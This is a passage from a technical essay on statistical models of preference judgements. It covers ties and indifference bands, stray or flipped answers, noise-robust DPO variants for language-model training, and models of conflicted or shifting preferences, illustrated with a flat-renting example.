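The width of a band has meaning only relative to the scale of the utilities or the noise. In the hard-band model, multiplying every utility and ε by ten changes no answer, so Guo and Sanner's ε = 10 can't be interpreted without their 1-to-100 scale. In the soft-band models, the answers determine βd and βε, and so the ratio of the band to the noise. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) counts K quantities that comparisons of K options can identify in Davidson's model, K − 1 for the relative worths and one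 for the frequency of ties.

Fixing the utility scale also fixes the units of ε. If rent has a weight of one and β is 1/60 per pound, then θ = 3 corresponds to a band of £66 either side of zero. The renter with an ε of £30 has a θ of 1.65 and says "equal" only 24% of the time when the flats are exactly equal, because the band is narrower than the noise and the sensed difference usually falls outside it.

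Sometimes the scale for pairwise judgements has to come from other data. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 45,900 judgements of Chinese paintings from experts, who could choose either painting or call a tie. Such judgements give scores in arbitrary units, which can't be compared between categories of painting, so they tied the scale to paintings that the same experts had consistently rated on a five-point scale. They used Davidson's model to check the results of another scoring method. Without the anchors, the average gap between the two sets of scores rose from 0.16 to 0.28 points.

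The simplest way to choose the width is to assume it. Chen and colleagues assume that people call two equally good responses a tie half the time, which gives θ = 3 and δ = 2. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) also takes Rao and Kupper's threshold as given when it derives how accurate the estimated utilities are. Its guarantees don't cover the case where the threshold is wrong.

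Estimating the width takes little extra work. Suppose 100 people compare two products, and 60 say "A", 20 say "equal" and 20 say "B". In the Glenn–David model, the share saying "A" or "equal" is Φ(β(d + ε)), and the share saying "B" or "equal" is Φ(β(ε − d)). These shares are 0.8 and 0.4, which correspond to 0.84 and −0.25 on the standard normal scale. Half the difference between these two normal values gives βd = 0.55, and half their sum gives βε = 0.29.

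Two numbers can always fit the answers about a single pair, so testing the model means checking whether one ε works for many pairs. In *A Comparison of Two Scaling Procedures in Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Ties*, Weng (1960) averaged the separate estimates of ε and compared the predicted answers with the real ones. The fit was acceptable in nine of 16 sets of colour and food comparisons.

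With many attributes, it is easier to estimate the utility weights and the threshold together by maximum likelihood. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) does this for Rao and Kupper's model by writing θ as 1 + exp(α) and searching over α, which keeps θ above one. If nobody says "equal", the best-fitting band has zero width, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

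A system that questions one person at a time gets too few ties for this, so it needs a prior for ε. In the original example of two flats, where d = 300 − 30v, the system might treat all values of v from £0 to £20 as equally likely, and ε as equally likely to be £30 or £90, with a hard band. If the renter answers "equal", v must be between £9 and £11 under the narrow band, which had a 10% chance, or between £7 and £13 under the wide band, which had a 30% chance. The answer therefore raises the probability of the wide band from 0.5 to 0.75, and the probability that v is between £9 and £11 becomes 0.5. If the system had assumed the narrow band, it would have been certain of that range.

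Using the same ε for everyone is risky because people differ in how finely they distinguish options, how much the outcome matters to them and how readily they use an "equal" button. For a renter whose v is £8, flat A is better by £60. If their ε is £90, they will answer "equal", and a system that assumes £30 will infer that v is between £9 and £11. If their ε is £30, they will answer "A", and a system that assumes £90 will infer that v is below £7. With hard bands, both errors rule out the true value of £8.

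Guo and Sanner acknowledge that the parameters of their simulated users would have to be fitted to a particular person or population, and Firth and colleagues expect the frequency of ties to vary with the setting. A hierarchical model handles this variation by giving each person their own ε, drawn from a distribution that it estimates from everyone's answers. Someone who has answered only three questions gets an ε close to the typical one, and the estimate depends more on their own answers as they give more of them.

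### How the band disappears under forced choice

All these estimates rely on "equal" answers. Forced choices provide none, and Horan points out that Luce's semiorders do not specify how a person chooses inside the band. The simplest assumption is a coin toss, which gives

P("A" when forced) = P("A") + ½ P("equal").

In Davidson's model with δ = 2, the forced-choice probability is exactly 1 / (1 + exp(−βd/2)), which is the Bradley–Terry model with half the precision. Forced choices alone therefore cannot show that the person would have said "equal" half the time when the options were equally good, however many choices are collected. In Rao and Kupper's model, the forced-choice probability is the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left by ε and the other shifted right by ε. With θ = 3, this average stays within about one percentage point of a single logistic curve with a precision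 of 0.81β. Telling the two apart would take more than a thousand answers, even on the most revealing question. When a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to forced choices, a band of indifference therefore appears as a lower estimate of β.

A hard band should be easier to spot in one person's answers, but studies usually pool answers from many people, which can hide it. A person with no noise picks A half the time inside the band and always or never outside it, so a plot of their choice probability against the difference between the options has a flat step of width 2ε. If ε varies between people according to an exponential distribution with mean m, the pooled probability of picking the better option is 1 − ½exp(−d/m) when the difference is d in its favour. This curve has no flat step, and mistakes become steadily rarer as d grows, as graded noise predicts, even though no one in the group has any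 noise.

In Horan's own model, a person first eliminates any option that is clearly worse and then chooses among the rest with probability proportional to their utility. With two options, the choice probability changes gradually inside the band and jumps to zero or one at its edge. This jump would make the band identifiable even in forced choices, but the model defines a clear preference as one where the person never picks the other option, so a single misplaced click would put a clearly ranked pair inside the band.

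People may also break ties by habit. Suppose a renter who follows Rao and Kupper's model takes the flat on the left whenever the two seem equal. With θ = 3 and two equally good flats, they pick flat A 75% of the time when it is on the left and 25% of the time when it is on the right. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal this habit. But the probability of picking A when it is on the left is 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d + ε))). A Bradley–Terry chooser who has no band and adds £66 to the value of whatever is on the left would pick A with the same probability.

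## The view that some answers do not reflect the utility at all

People who hold this view think that a small share of answers comes from things like a slip of the thumb, and that even a huge utility difference would not eliminate such answers. A renter is just as likely to pick a flat by accident when the other is £360 better as when the two are equal.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, name several causes of such answers in the data that train language models: inattention, misunderstood questions, accidental clicks, inconsistent instructions, and raters who make little effort or are hostile. Someone who clicks without reading gives answers that carry no information, while someone who thinks the question asks for the worse option reliably gives reversed answers. A model of such answers therefore needs to specify what pattern they follow as well as how common they are.

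The idea comes from robust statistics. In the 1960s Peter Huber studied measurements that mostly follow a normal distribution, with a small share coming from an unknown distribution. He wanted estimates that a few extreme measurements could not badly distort. Economists who run choice experiments call an answer that does not reflect the utility a "tremble". *Testing for the presence of a tremble in economic experiments* (Moffatt and Peters, 2001) defines a tremble as a decision made completely at random, whatever the options are. Psychophysicists, who study how people perceive things like faint lights and small differences in weight, call it a "lapse". For example, an observer who blinks when a light flashes has to guess, however bright the light was.

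### The mixture, and three kinds of stray answer

All three fields use essentially the same formula. If r is the answer, then

P(r | d) = (1 − λ) × P₀(r | d) + λ × q(r).

Here P₀ is the response model for a person who is paying attention, such as Bradley–Terry, λ is the contamination rate, and q(r) is the probability that a stray answer is r. As d grows, the probability of "A" levels off at 1 − λq("B") instead of approaching one. Psychophysicists usually call the gap, λq("B"), the "lapse rate", so a 5% lapse rate corresponds to a λ of 10% if stray answers split evenly between "A" and "B".

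The simplest choice of q is a coin toss. Writing p for P₀("A" | d), this gives

P("A") = (1 − λ)p + λ/2.

With λ = 0.1, the probability stays between 5% and 95%. Now suppose instead that the person always pays attention, but the form records the opposite of the intended answer with probability f. Then

P("A") = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = (1 − 2f)p + f,

which is the same formula when f = λ/2. Random answering 10% of the time and flipping 5% of answers are indistinguishable in two-answer data, because half of all coin tosses happen to land on the intended answer.

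If every stray answer is the opposite of the intended one, λ is the flip probability, and P("A") stays between 10% and 90%. Strictly, q then depends on the utility, because the intended answer does. A flip probability above one half would make the answers informative again, but in reverse. A utility u with flip probability f predicts exactly the same answers as −u with flip probability 1 − f, so the answers alone cannot distinguish the two. Modellers usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming that most answers are right. For a hostile rater, they would need other evidence, such as questions with known answers.

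Stray answers can also favour one side. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a distracted renter picks the flat on the left 80% of the time. The renter then picks a much worse flat about 8% of the time if it is on the left and 2% if it is on the right. If distracted renters always picked the left, the penalty for a mistaken click on the right could again be arbitrarily large, because q would give that click no probability. A habit of picking the left only when two flats seem equal has a different effect, because it disappears when one flat is clearly better.

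### Adding a band of indifference

With three answers, P₀ can include a band, and q has to cover "equal" as well. If the band is hard and stray answers are evenly spread, then

P("A") = 1 − λ + λ/3 if d > ε, and λ/3 otherwise,
P("equal") = 1 − λ + λ/3 if −ε ≤ d ≤ ε, and λ/3 otherwise,
P("B") = 1 − λ + λ/3 if d < −ε, and λ/3 otherwise.

The earlier example has a standard normal prior for d and an ε of 0.5. Without contamination, the answer "equal" rules out everything outside the band and leaves a variance of 0.08. With λ = 0.1, a probability of 0.05 remains outside the band and the variance doubles to 0.16. The estimate is less precise, but it can still be corrected if the answer was a slip.

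Modelling contamination also limits the damage when someone presses "equal" to finish a survey faster. Under the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3, an "equal" answer favours d = 0 over βd = 6 by 76 to 1. If a share λ = 0.1 of answers are stray and spread evenly across the options, the ratio falls to 12 to 1. If 80% of the stray answers are "equal", which seems plausible for a hurried person, it falls to 6 to 1.

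Flips are harder to extend to three answers because "equal" has no opposite. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers for testing robot-learning methods. In their general recipe, a teacher answers "equal" whenever the total rewards of two clips differ by less than a threshold. Otherwise, it chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule and flips the choice with a fixed probability. Mistakes therefore never produce or replace an "equal" answer, which makes "equal" perfectly reliable. Real people may use the button less reliably.

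Lee and colleagues varied one trait at a time, so they did not test the band and the flips together. The learners always fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. They often did badly with a teacher who flipped 10% of answers. The "equal" answers caused no such trouble, and on a difficult task with a four-legged robot, these answers were more useful than perfect forced choices. In these simulations, at least, leaving the band out of the model did less harm than leaving out mistakes.

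### How much a contradiction can cost

The loss for an answer is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, in nats. The table gives the loss for an answer that contradicts a utility difference of size d, with stray answers split evenly, β = 1 and λ = 0.1. "Pull" is the rate at which the loss changes with d, so it measures how strongly the answer pushes the estimate towards a smaller difference.

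| d | Cost, graded noise | Cost, λ = 0.1 | Pull, graded noise | Pull, λ = 0.1 | Probability that the answer is stray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 2.72 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 2.95 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 12.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

For d = 6, the loss is −ln(0.9 × 0.00247 + 0.05) = 2.95. It never exceeds −ln(λ/2), which is about 3.00, because a stray answer has a probability of at least λ/2.

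The pull rises at first, peaks at 0.63 when d is about 1.5, and then falls back towards zero. The last column explains why. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer r is stray is

λq(r) / P(r | d),

and the pull under the mixture is the ordinary pull multiplied by the probability that the answer is genuine. Contradicting a difference of 2 is still mostly evidence about the utility. Contradicting a difference of 6 is almost entirely evidence that the person slipped.

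In the earlier choice between £4 and £16 a minute, one wrong click on the £360 question cancelled out about 14 correct answers to the £60 question. With λ = 0.1, the same wrong click favours £16 by only about 10 to 1 and cancels out six or seven correct answers.

Surprising answers that reflect the renter's true preferences also lose influence. If the renter really does value a minute at £16, the system needs more answers to infer this. But the limit applies to each answer separately, so a person who keeps giving the same surprising answer will still change the estimate. For example, three answers that each contradict a utility difference of 6 lower the log-likelihood by 8.9 nats in total.

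### Why the likelihood can have two peaks

The log-likelihood of a contradictory answer is concave in d up to the point where the answer's pull is strongest, and convex beyond it. Because the log-likelihood is no longer concave throughout, a search may get stuck at the wrong maximum.

Suppose a renter answers seven questions about pairs of flats whose commutes differ by an hour, with β = 1/60 per pound. Two answers suggest that a minute is worth more than £2, three suggest less than £6, and two suggest more than £14. A Bradley–Terry fit gives a compromise of about £6.70. With λ = 0.1, the likelihood has one peak near £4, which treats the two answers suggesting more than £14 as slips. It is also fairly high near £20, which treats the three answers suggesting less than £6 as slips. A value near £4 fits about 11 times as well as one near £20, and hundreds of times as well as £10.

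Two peaks fairly describe those answers, and a Bayesian system can keep both and ask another question. A method that reports a single best estimate may settle on either peak, depending on where its search begins. The usual precaution is to start from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit or try several starting points.

### From a fixed 10% to one weight per answer in AI training

Christiano and colleagues used the coin-toss mixture to train simulated robots and game-playing systems. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater responds uniformly at random, reasoning that people have a constant chance of error that does not fall to zero even when the rewards differ greatly. The mixture also reduces the loss from ties, which they split into half-votes. When βd = 6, the loss from a tie is 1.50 nats instead of 3.00.

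*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the earlier study does not explain where the 10% came from, and estimates the rate from data instead. It sets λ to 1 / (1 + exp(−c)) and fits c, so λ stays between zero and one whatever the value of c.

#### Conservative and robust DPO

Developers of language models brought the idea into DPO as a flip probability f. Write m for βd measured in the direction of the recorded answer, so that m is negative when the model disagrees with the rater, and σ(m) for 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). Ordinary DPO minimises −ln σ(m). The exact cost under random flips is

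−ln[(1 − f)σ(m) + fσ(−m)].

In 2023 Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO, which averages the costs of the two possible labels instead of their probabilities:

−(1 − f) ln σ(m) − f ln σ(−m) = −ln σ(m) + fm.

This is never lower than the exact cost, by Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead and rescale:

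[−(1 − f) ln σ(m) + f ln σ(−m)] / (1 − 2f) = −ln σ(m) − fm / (1 − 2f).

Averaged over the random flips, the robust DPO loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. The two methods therefore adjust DPO in opposite directions, with conservative DPO penalizing confidence and robust DPO rewarding it.

The table compares the methods at f = 0.05, which is equivalent to λ = 0.1. The last column shows the βd that each method would learn from unlimited answers about a pair whose true βd is 2.

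| Method | Cost of contradicting βd = 6 | Pull of that answer | Learned βd when the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.00 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| Conservative DPO | 5.70 | 0.95 | 1.44 |
| Robust DPO | 6.34 | 1.05 | 2.00 |
| Exact flip likelihood | 2.95 | 0.04 | 2.00 |

Flipped answers make people look less decisive than they are. Conservative DPO exaggerates this effect instead of correcting it, because it lowers confidence in general. Robust DPO corrects the effect on average, but it gives a single stray answer to an obvious question slightly more influence than ordinary DPO does. Only the exact likelihood both corrects the effect and limits the influence of stray answers, and it is the only one of the four methods whose loss is not a convex function of m.

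Chowdhury and colleagues criticise the exact likelihood as biased because its loss, averaged over flips, differs from the loss on clean labels. This difference does not bias the estimated utility. If the flip probability is right, the average loss is still lowest at the true utility, as the last row shows. They also prove that flips increase the bound on robust DPO's error only by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f), which is 1.1 when f is 5% and 5 when it is 40%. The proof assumes a simplified language model and a known f, but in practice they choose f by cross-validation.

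#### Different reliabilities for different raters

A single flip probability treats a careful rater and a careless one alike. Cao and colleagues give each rater k a reliability η, the probability that a recorded answer matches the correct one. If the language model currently gives the recorded answer a probability of p, the probability that the answer is correct is

w = ηp / [ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)].

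Their method alternates between two steps. The first computes w for every answer. The second trains the model with weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on the opposite label, and resets each rater's reliability to the average w of their answers. With η = 0.95, an answer that contradicts a βd of 6 gets a w of 0.045, so training mostly pushes the model toward the opposite label.

On a data set with 227 human raters, this raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on a standard benchmark from 36.7% to 41.1%, and Mistral 7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. However, the procedure is somewhat circular because it uses the model's current predictions to judge the raters. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead to high confidence in the wrong labels.

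*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds ties, which makes it the closest counterpart in language-model training to a band combined with contamination. It gives each pair three weights, for a clean label, a flipped label and a tie, based on how far the model's margin m is above or below its running average. In the training signal, the clean term reinforces the label, the flipped term reverses it, and the tie term pushes m towards zero. Across 57 combinations of data set, model and benchmark, the method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the next-best method won 55.5%.

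Cho and colleagues state that these weights are not calibrated probabilities. A high tie weight can mean that two responses are equally good, or only that the model has not yet learned to tell them apart, so it does not measure how often raters are indifferent.

#### One weight per comparison

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, go further and give every comparison its own weight w, so that

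P(recorded answer) = w × P₀(recorded answer) + (1 − w) × P₀(opposite answer).

A weight w of one gives ordinary DPO, one half makes the comparison uninformative, and zero reverses it. On its own, this model is too flexible. The best fit would set w to one wherever the utility matches the label and to zero wherever it doesn't, so the model could fit any utility to the data by reversing every answer that contradicts it.

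A penalty on −ln w makes it possible to estimate the weights. The penalty is zero when w = 1 and rises steeply at first, so a small disagreement leaves the weight at exactly one. It then levels off, so the penalty for a complete reversal is finite. The method starts from an ordinary DPO fit, then alternates between updating the weights with a formula and training the model with those weights. Because margins grow during training, it first divides them by a robust measure of their spread.

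In the language-model experiments, a comparison lost weight once the model contradicted it by more than 0.85 of these units. A contradiction of two units left a weight of 0.66 after the first update. With these settings, even the most extreme contradiction ended up with a weight of about 0.54, so the method almost ignored such answers but never reversed them.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method. If a label is equally likely to be right or flipped, and the true utility is known, the best possible guess about which it is will be wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|βd|)), which is 12% when |βd| is 2 and 0.25% when it is 6. Identifying every flip among n comparisons requires margins |βd| of around ln n, or nearly 10 for the 19,852 comparisons in their experiment. Mistaken answers to close questions cannot be detected individually, though they also do the least harm.

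In simulations with random flips, the method had an average relative error of 0.381, compared with 0.632 for ordinary logistic regression. A 1988 method by J. B. Copas, which uses the exact flip likelihood with a single rate, had an error of 0.385. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from limiting the influence of contradictions, and separate weights added little. The weights helped more when no labels were flipped, where the error was 0.178 compared with 0.311 for Copas's method. They also identified individual flips well. When flips affected only clear-cut comparisons, 91% of the labels the method flagged were wrong.

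The next table shows how a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, performed after Luo and colleagues randomly flipped some of its training labels. The figures are win rates against ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
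| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Conservative DPO did worse than no correction, as its extra shrinkage would suggest. The two newest methods did no worse as flips increased, but they may not have achieved this by finding the flips. Both already beat DPO on the original labels. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels, and still matched reliability-weighted DPO, which put 26–51% of its corrections on flipped labels. Some of the benefit probably comes from restraining the model in general. The experiment did not include the exact flip likelihood, which would have shown whether a single rate is enough here too.

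### A budget of inconsistency instead of a probability

Vayanos and colleagues update on answers without using error probabilities. Their elicitation system for housing policy allows an inconsistency εₖ ≥ 0 on each question k. The answer "A" requires d > −εₖ, "B" requires d < εₖ, and "equal" requires d to lie between −εₖ and εₖ. A utility stays in consideration if these requirements can all be met with inconsistencies that total at most a budget Γ.

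This suits high-stakes decisions, because the system can recommend the policy with the best worst case across the remaining utilities. It also handles "equal" answers without a fixed indifference band. An "equal" answer imposes the requirements of both "A" and "B", so it narrows the possibilities at least as much as either answer alone. Vayanos and colleagues use a result of this kind to leave out "equal" when they plan for the least helpful answers.

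Someone still has to choose Γ. If each option's utility has a normal disturbance with standard deviation s, they suggest

Γ = 2s√K × erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

for K questions, where p is the desired probability that the budget is large enough and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. A disturbance of about £68 matches the precision of the renter in the earlier examples. Ten questions and a p of 95% then give a budget of about £500. The renter's first answer about the original two flats rules out nothing, because no v between £0 and £20 would make that answer wrong by more than £300. The budget starts to matter only as the answers accumulate.

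The budget also treats a stray click very differently from how a contamination model does. Picking a flat that is £360 worse uses up £360 of the budget, and a second such click exceeds it and rules out the true utility. Vayanos and colleagues argue that their approach is more realistic than a 2013 method by Bertsimas and O'Hair, which limits the number of wrong answers, because theirs allows inconsistency only when a person marginally prefers one option. Graded noise rests on the same assumption. For a person who occasionally misreads a question, the model needs to limit the number of wrong answers instead, because that limit counts a large mistake the same as a small one.

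### Does contamination excuse a wrong utility?

Critics of the mixture can object that it lets a modeller attribute the model's failures to the person's carelessness. Suppose a renter refuses to live in a basement, but the utility includes only rent and commute. If 5% of the questions offer a cheap basement flat near work, the renter's refusals contradict large utility differences. A fitted λ of about 0.1 accounts for all these refusals. The model then fits the answers well, but it treats one answer in ten as careless and recommends a basement flat.

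The same danger exists when the model estimates reliability for each rater. A rater with unusual values disagrees with the majority on certain topics, and the model may learn to discount that rater's answers. A related problem appears in economics, in Ok and Tserenjigmid's *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023). Their index of rationality falls as trembles become more common, but only up to a threshold. Beyond it, they see no reason to call trembles mistakes, because the choices increasingly resemble those of someone indifferent between all the options.

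A Bradley–Terry model, which leaves out λ, would lower β or distort the value of a minute, and it would still recommend the basement. Leaving out λ would therefore not reveal the basement problem by itself, although the misfit might be easier to notice. A large fitted λ should also make the analyst suspect a misfit.

If the mixture is right, stray answers should be scattered across questions, but the renter's refusals all involve basements. Repeating a question gives stronger evidence. The renter would refuse again about 95% of the time if they hate basements, but only about 5% of the time if the first refusal was a slip, so a second refusal favours a missing attribute by 19 to 1. This test works only if slips are independent, because a misunderstanding of the question could also produce the same answer twice. The modeller would then have to ask the renter why they refused.

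The best-fitting utility can also be found without knowing the error rate. Suppose an attentive person never errs, so λ covers all mistakes, and each question has two possible answers. At λ = 0.1, an answer that contradicts the utility then lowers the log-likelihood by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 nats more than one that agrees with it, however large the utility difference. For any λ below one, the best-fitting utility is therefore the one that contradicts the fewest answers.

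In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) prove that an estimator of this type finds the true preference given enough randomly chosen questions, provided that the person picks the better option more than half the time and the preferences meet some regularity conditions. The modeller does not have to know the probability of error or assume a particular formula for the utility. If the estimates settle on a preference that a modeller's formula cannot produce, such as one that depends on basements, then the mismatch is due to the formula rather than to careless answers. But this takes many more answers than most people will give, and it recovers only how the person ranks the options. The system still needs a value for λ to determine how confident to be in that ranking after ten questions.

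## The view that hesitation and reversals come from conflict or changing preferences

Graded noise, indifference bands and contamination rates all assume that a person has one fixed utility for each option. Critics think this assumption misses two common situations, in which a person is torn between conflicting values or sincerely prefers A on Monday and B on Thursday. People in either situation can answer carefully and care a great deal about the outcome.

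Flanigan and Si quote an interview in which someone had to choose between two kidney patients. One would live 10 more years and had a dependent, while the other would live 20 more years and had none. The person thought about what ten years would mean for a child and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of 20 such interviews for signs of indecision, like going back and forth or expressing discomfort, and found at least one in 18 of them. People may voice more doubt to an interviewer than they feel when clicking through a survey, but this person was clearly not indifferent.

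### Strong reasons on both sides

In Flanigan and Si's model, a person has several priorities, each with a weight and each giving its own verdict on the options. The model adds up the reasons for A and the reasons for B separately. The difference between the two totals is the usual utility difference, d, and their sum, T, measures how much is at stake. Two thresholds, here written τ and ρ, then determine the person's state:

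- If T is below τ, the person is indifferent.
- If T is at least τ but the size of d is less than ρT, the person is torn.
- Otherwise, the person prefers the option with the higher utility.

The table applies this to a renter who values a minute at £10, with τ = £50 and ρ = 0.25.

| Flat A compared with flat B | Reasons for A (£) | Reasons for B (£) | d (£) | T (£) | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
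| £10 cheaper, 1 minute further | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | Indifferent |
| £300 cheaper, 30 minutes further | 300 | 300 | 0 | 600 | Torn |
| £120 cheaper, same commute | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 | Prefers A |
| £600 cheaper, 48 minutes further | 600 | 480 | 120 | 1,080 | Torn |

Flat A is better by £120 in both of the last two rows, so any response model that depends only on d must predict the same answers to both questions. With a β of 1/60 per pound, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the renter picks flat A 88% of the time. Flanigan and Si's model, when T is at least τ, gives

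P("A") = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d − ρT))),
P("B") = 1 / (1 + exp(β(d + ρT))),

and "torn" takes the remaining probability. This is Rao and Kupper's formula with ρT in place of ε, so it describes a band that widens as more is at stake. The renter picks flat A 82% of the time when the commutes are the same, but only 8% of the time when it adds 48 minutes, and says "torn" 92% of the time.

The full model has four answers: "A", "B", "indifferent" and "torn". A three-answer version combines the last two into "undecided". If both thresholds are zero, neither "indifferent" nor "torn" can occur, and the model reduces to ordinary graded noise.

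### What a learner loses when torn people have to choose

Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people choosing which of five candidates should receive something. Each candidate had five attributes, scored from zero to one, and each person had their own weights for the attributes. The learner selected the forced-choice questions expected to be most informative and assumed that the answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. But the simulated people followed it only when they had a clear preference. When they were torn or indifferent (both thresholds were 0.25), they chose in one of three ways.

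| How an undecided person chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is the utility lost by following the learned weights, as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is the utility lost in the most damaging decision, as a share of the largest possible gap.

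The learned weights were further off than the average losses suggest. Their total error was between 14% and 24% of the maximum, compared with almost none when people followed the Bradley–Terry model throughout. In 38 of the 40 runs, people who fell back on their most important priority made it look even more important than it was. Such errors hardly matter for a system that makes many routine choices, but they matter more if someone reads the weights as a statement of what the person values, or if one bad decision could do great harm.

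The set-up probably made the coin-toss result worse. The learner's weights had to add up to one and the precision β was fixed at its true value of ten, so the learner couldn't account for the coin tosses by lowering β, as a Bradley–Terry fit normally would. It had to distort the weights instead. Estimating β would help less with the other two habits, because they push the answers in a particular direction.

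### What a learner gains from "undecided"

In a second set of simulations, the simulated people could report indecision, and each learner had 100 questions. With both thresholds at 0.4, the four-answer learner's total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 by the end, out of a maximum of two. A learner that discarded undecided answers finished with an error of 0.34. Another learner assumed that people settle every question by the Bradley–Terry rule, and it finished at 0.16 even though its simulated people did exactly that.

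Undecided answers are informative because they confine the weights to a narrow region, as "equal" answers did under the hard band. Discarding them also biases the estimates, as it does in Rao and Kupper's model. The advantage over Bradley–Terry answers disappeared only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about most pairs.

Separating "torn" from "indifferent" made almost no difference to how fast the learner found the weights. Giving the learner the thresholds in advance, instead of having it estimate them, also made little difference.

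These gains depend on people using the extra answers very reliably. In the simulations, a person always said "indifferent" when T was below τ and never when it was above. Each answer therefore gave the learner exact information about T, which no real survey could do. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse an undecided button to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the benefit could be smaller if the learner did not choose its own questions. McElfresh and colleagues found that people do use such a button in surveys about kidney allocation, but that doesn't show that they use it this precisely.

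### A new utility for every answer

Random-preference models explain reversals without conflict or mistakes. Each time a question comes up, the person draws a utility from a distribution and answers correctly for that utility. A renter might value a minute at £6 after a pleasant journey and at £14 after a delayed one. They could then be right to pick the cheaper flat after the pleasant journey and the closer one after the delayed journey.

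A random-preference model resembles graded noise, but it randomly varies the value of a minute, v, instead of adding a disturbance to the value of each flat. The table compares a graded-noise renter, whose v is always £8, with a renter whose v follows a normal distribution with mean £8 and standard deviation £3.26. I chose the standard deviation so that the two renters agree on the first question.

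| Flat A compared with flat B | Graded noise: picks A | Random preference: picks A |
|---|---|---|
| £300 cheaper, 30 minutes further | 73% | 73% |
| £10 cheaper, 1 minute further | 51% | 73% |
| £30 cheaper, same commute | 62% | 100% |

The first two questions have the same break-even value of £10 a minute, so any draw of v gives the same answer to both. Under graded noise, reducing the amounts in the question reduces d, which brings the choice close to 50/50.

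In the last row, flat B is a dominated option, meaning it is worse in one respect and better in none. No value of v makes it the right choice, so the random-preference renter never picks it, but the graded-noise renter picks it 38% of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) draw the same contrast for gambles in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. If people draw a new expected-utility function for each choice, they never pick a gamble that is worse whatever their attitude to risk, but they sometimes do if they instead add independent noise to each gamble's value.

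Echenique and Tserenjigmid also discuss a version of the shrinking test. The first pair offers a choice between a sure payment and a larger but risky one, and the second pair multiplies both chances of winning by the same fraction. Random expected utility predicts that the same share of people will take the safer option in both pairs. Additive noise predicts a share closer to half in the second pair, but no change in which option the majority chooses. In 41% of 143 experiments, the majority switched from the safer option to the riskier one, and in 7% it switched the other way. Neither kind of randomness can explain these switches if people maximise expected utility, so the form of the utility must also be wrong in those cases.

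A pure random-preference model has the same weakness as the noise-free rule. If the renter once clicks on the more expensive of two otherwise identical flats, that answer has probability zero under every possible distribution of v. The model needs a contamination rate to give such answers a positive probability.

### Telling a slip from a change of mind

If someone answers "A" on Monday and "B" on Thursday, they may have made a mistake or changed their mind. Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues separate the two by asking each question twice within a session and again in later sessions. Their true-and-error model assumes that true preferences stay the same within a block of questions but may differ between blocks (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012, *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*). Under this assumption, a reversal within a block must be an error. To keep people from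 repeating their earlier answers, researchers usually put filler questions between the repeats and sometimes show the options in reverse order (*Individual true and error model*, 2020).

In the simplest version, the person truly prefers A in a given session with probability p, and each answer is wrong with probability e. The two answers in a session then have these probabilities:

P(both "A") = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²,
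P(both "B") = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²,
P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e).

The last line does not contain p, so we can calculate the error rate from reversals within a session alone. If 9.5% of the pairs conflict, e is 5%. The next table compares two people who both say "A" 77% of the time overall. One person's preference changes between sessions, with p = 0.8 and e = 0.05, while the other person's answers are all independent.

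| Two answers in one session | Preference changes between sessions | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both "A" | 72% | 59% |
| One of each | 10% | 35% |
| Both "B" | 18% | 5% |

If the first person's preference is redrawn each session, their answers from different sessions conflict 35% of the time, as do the second person's. A survey that asks each question once per session therefore cannot distinguish the two people. Graded noise, contamination and coin tosses inside a band all normally predict the second person's pattern, because the chance of each answer stays the same. Birnbaum (2013) stresses that answers stop being independent when true preferences change from block to block, even if the errors are independent.

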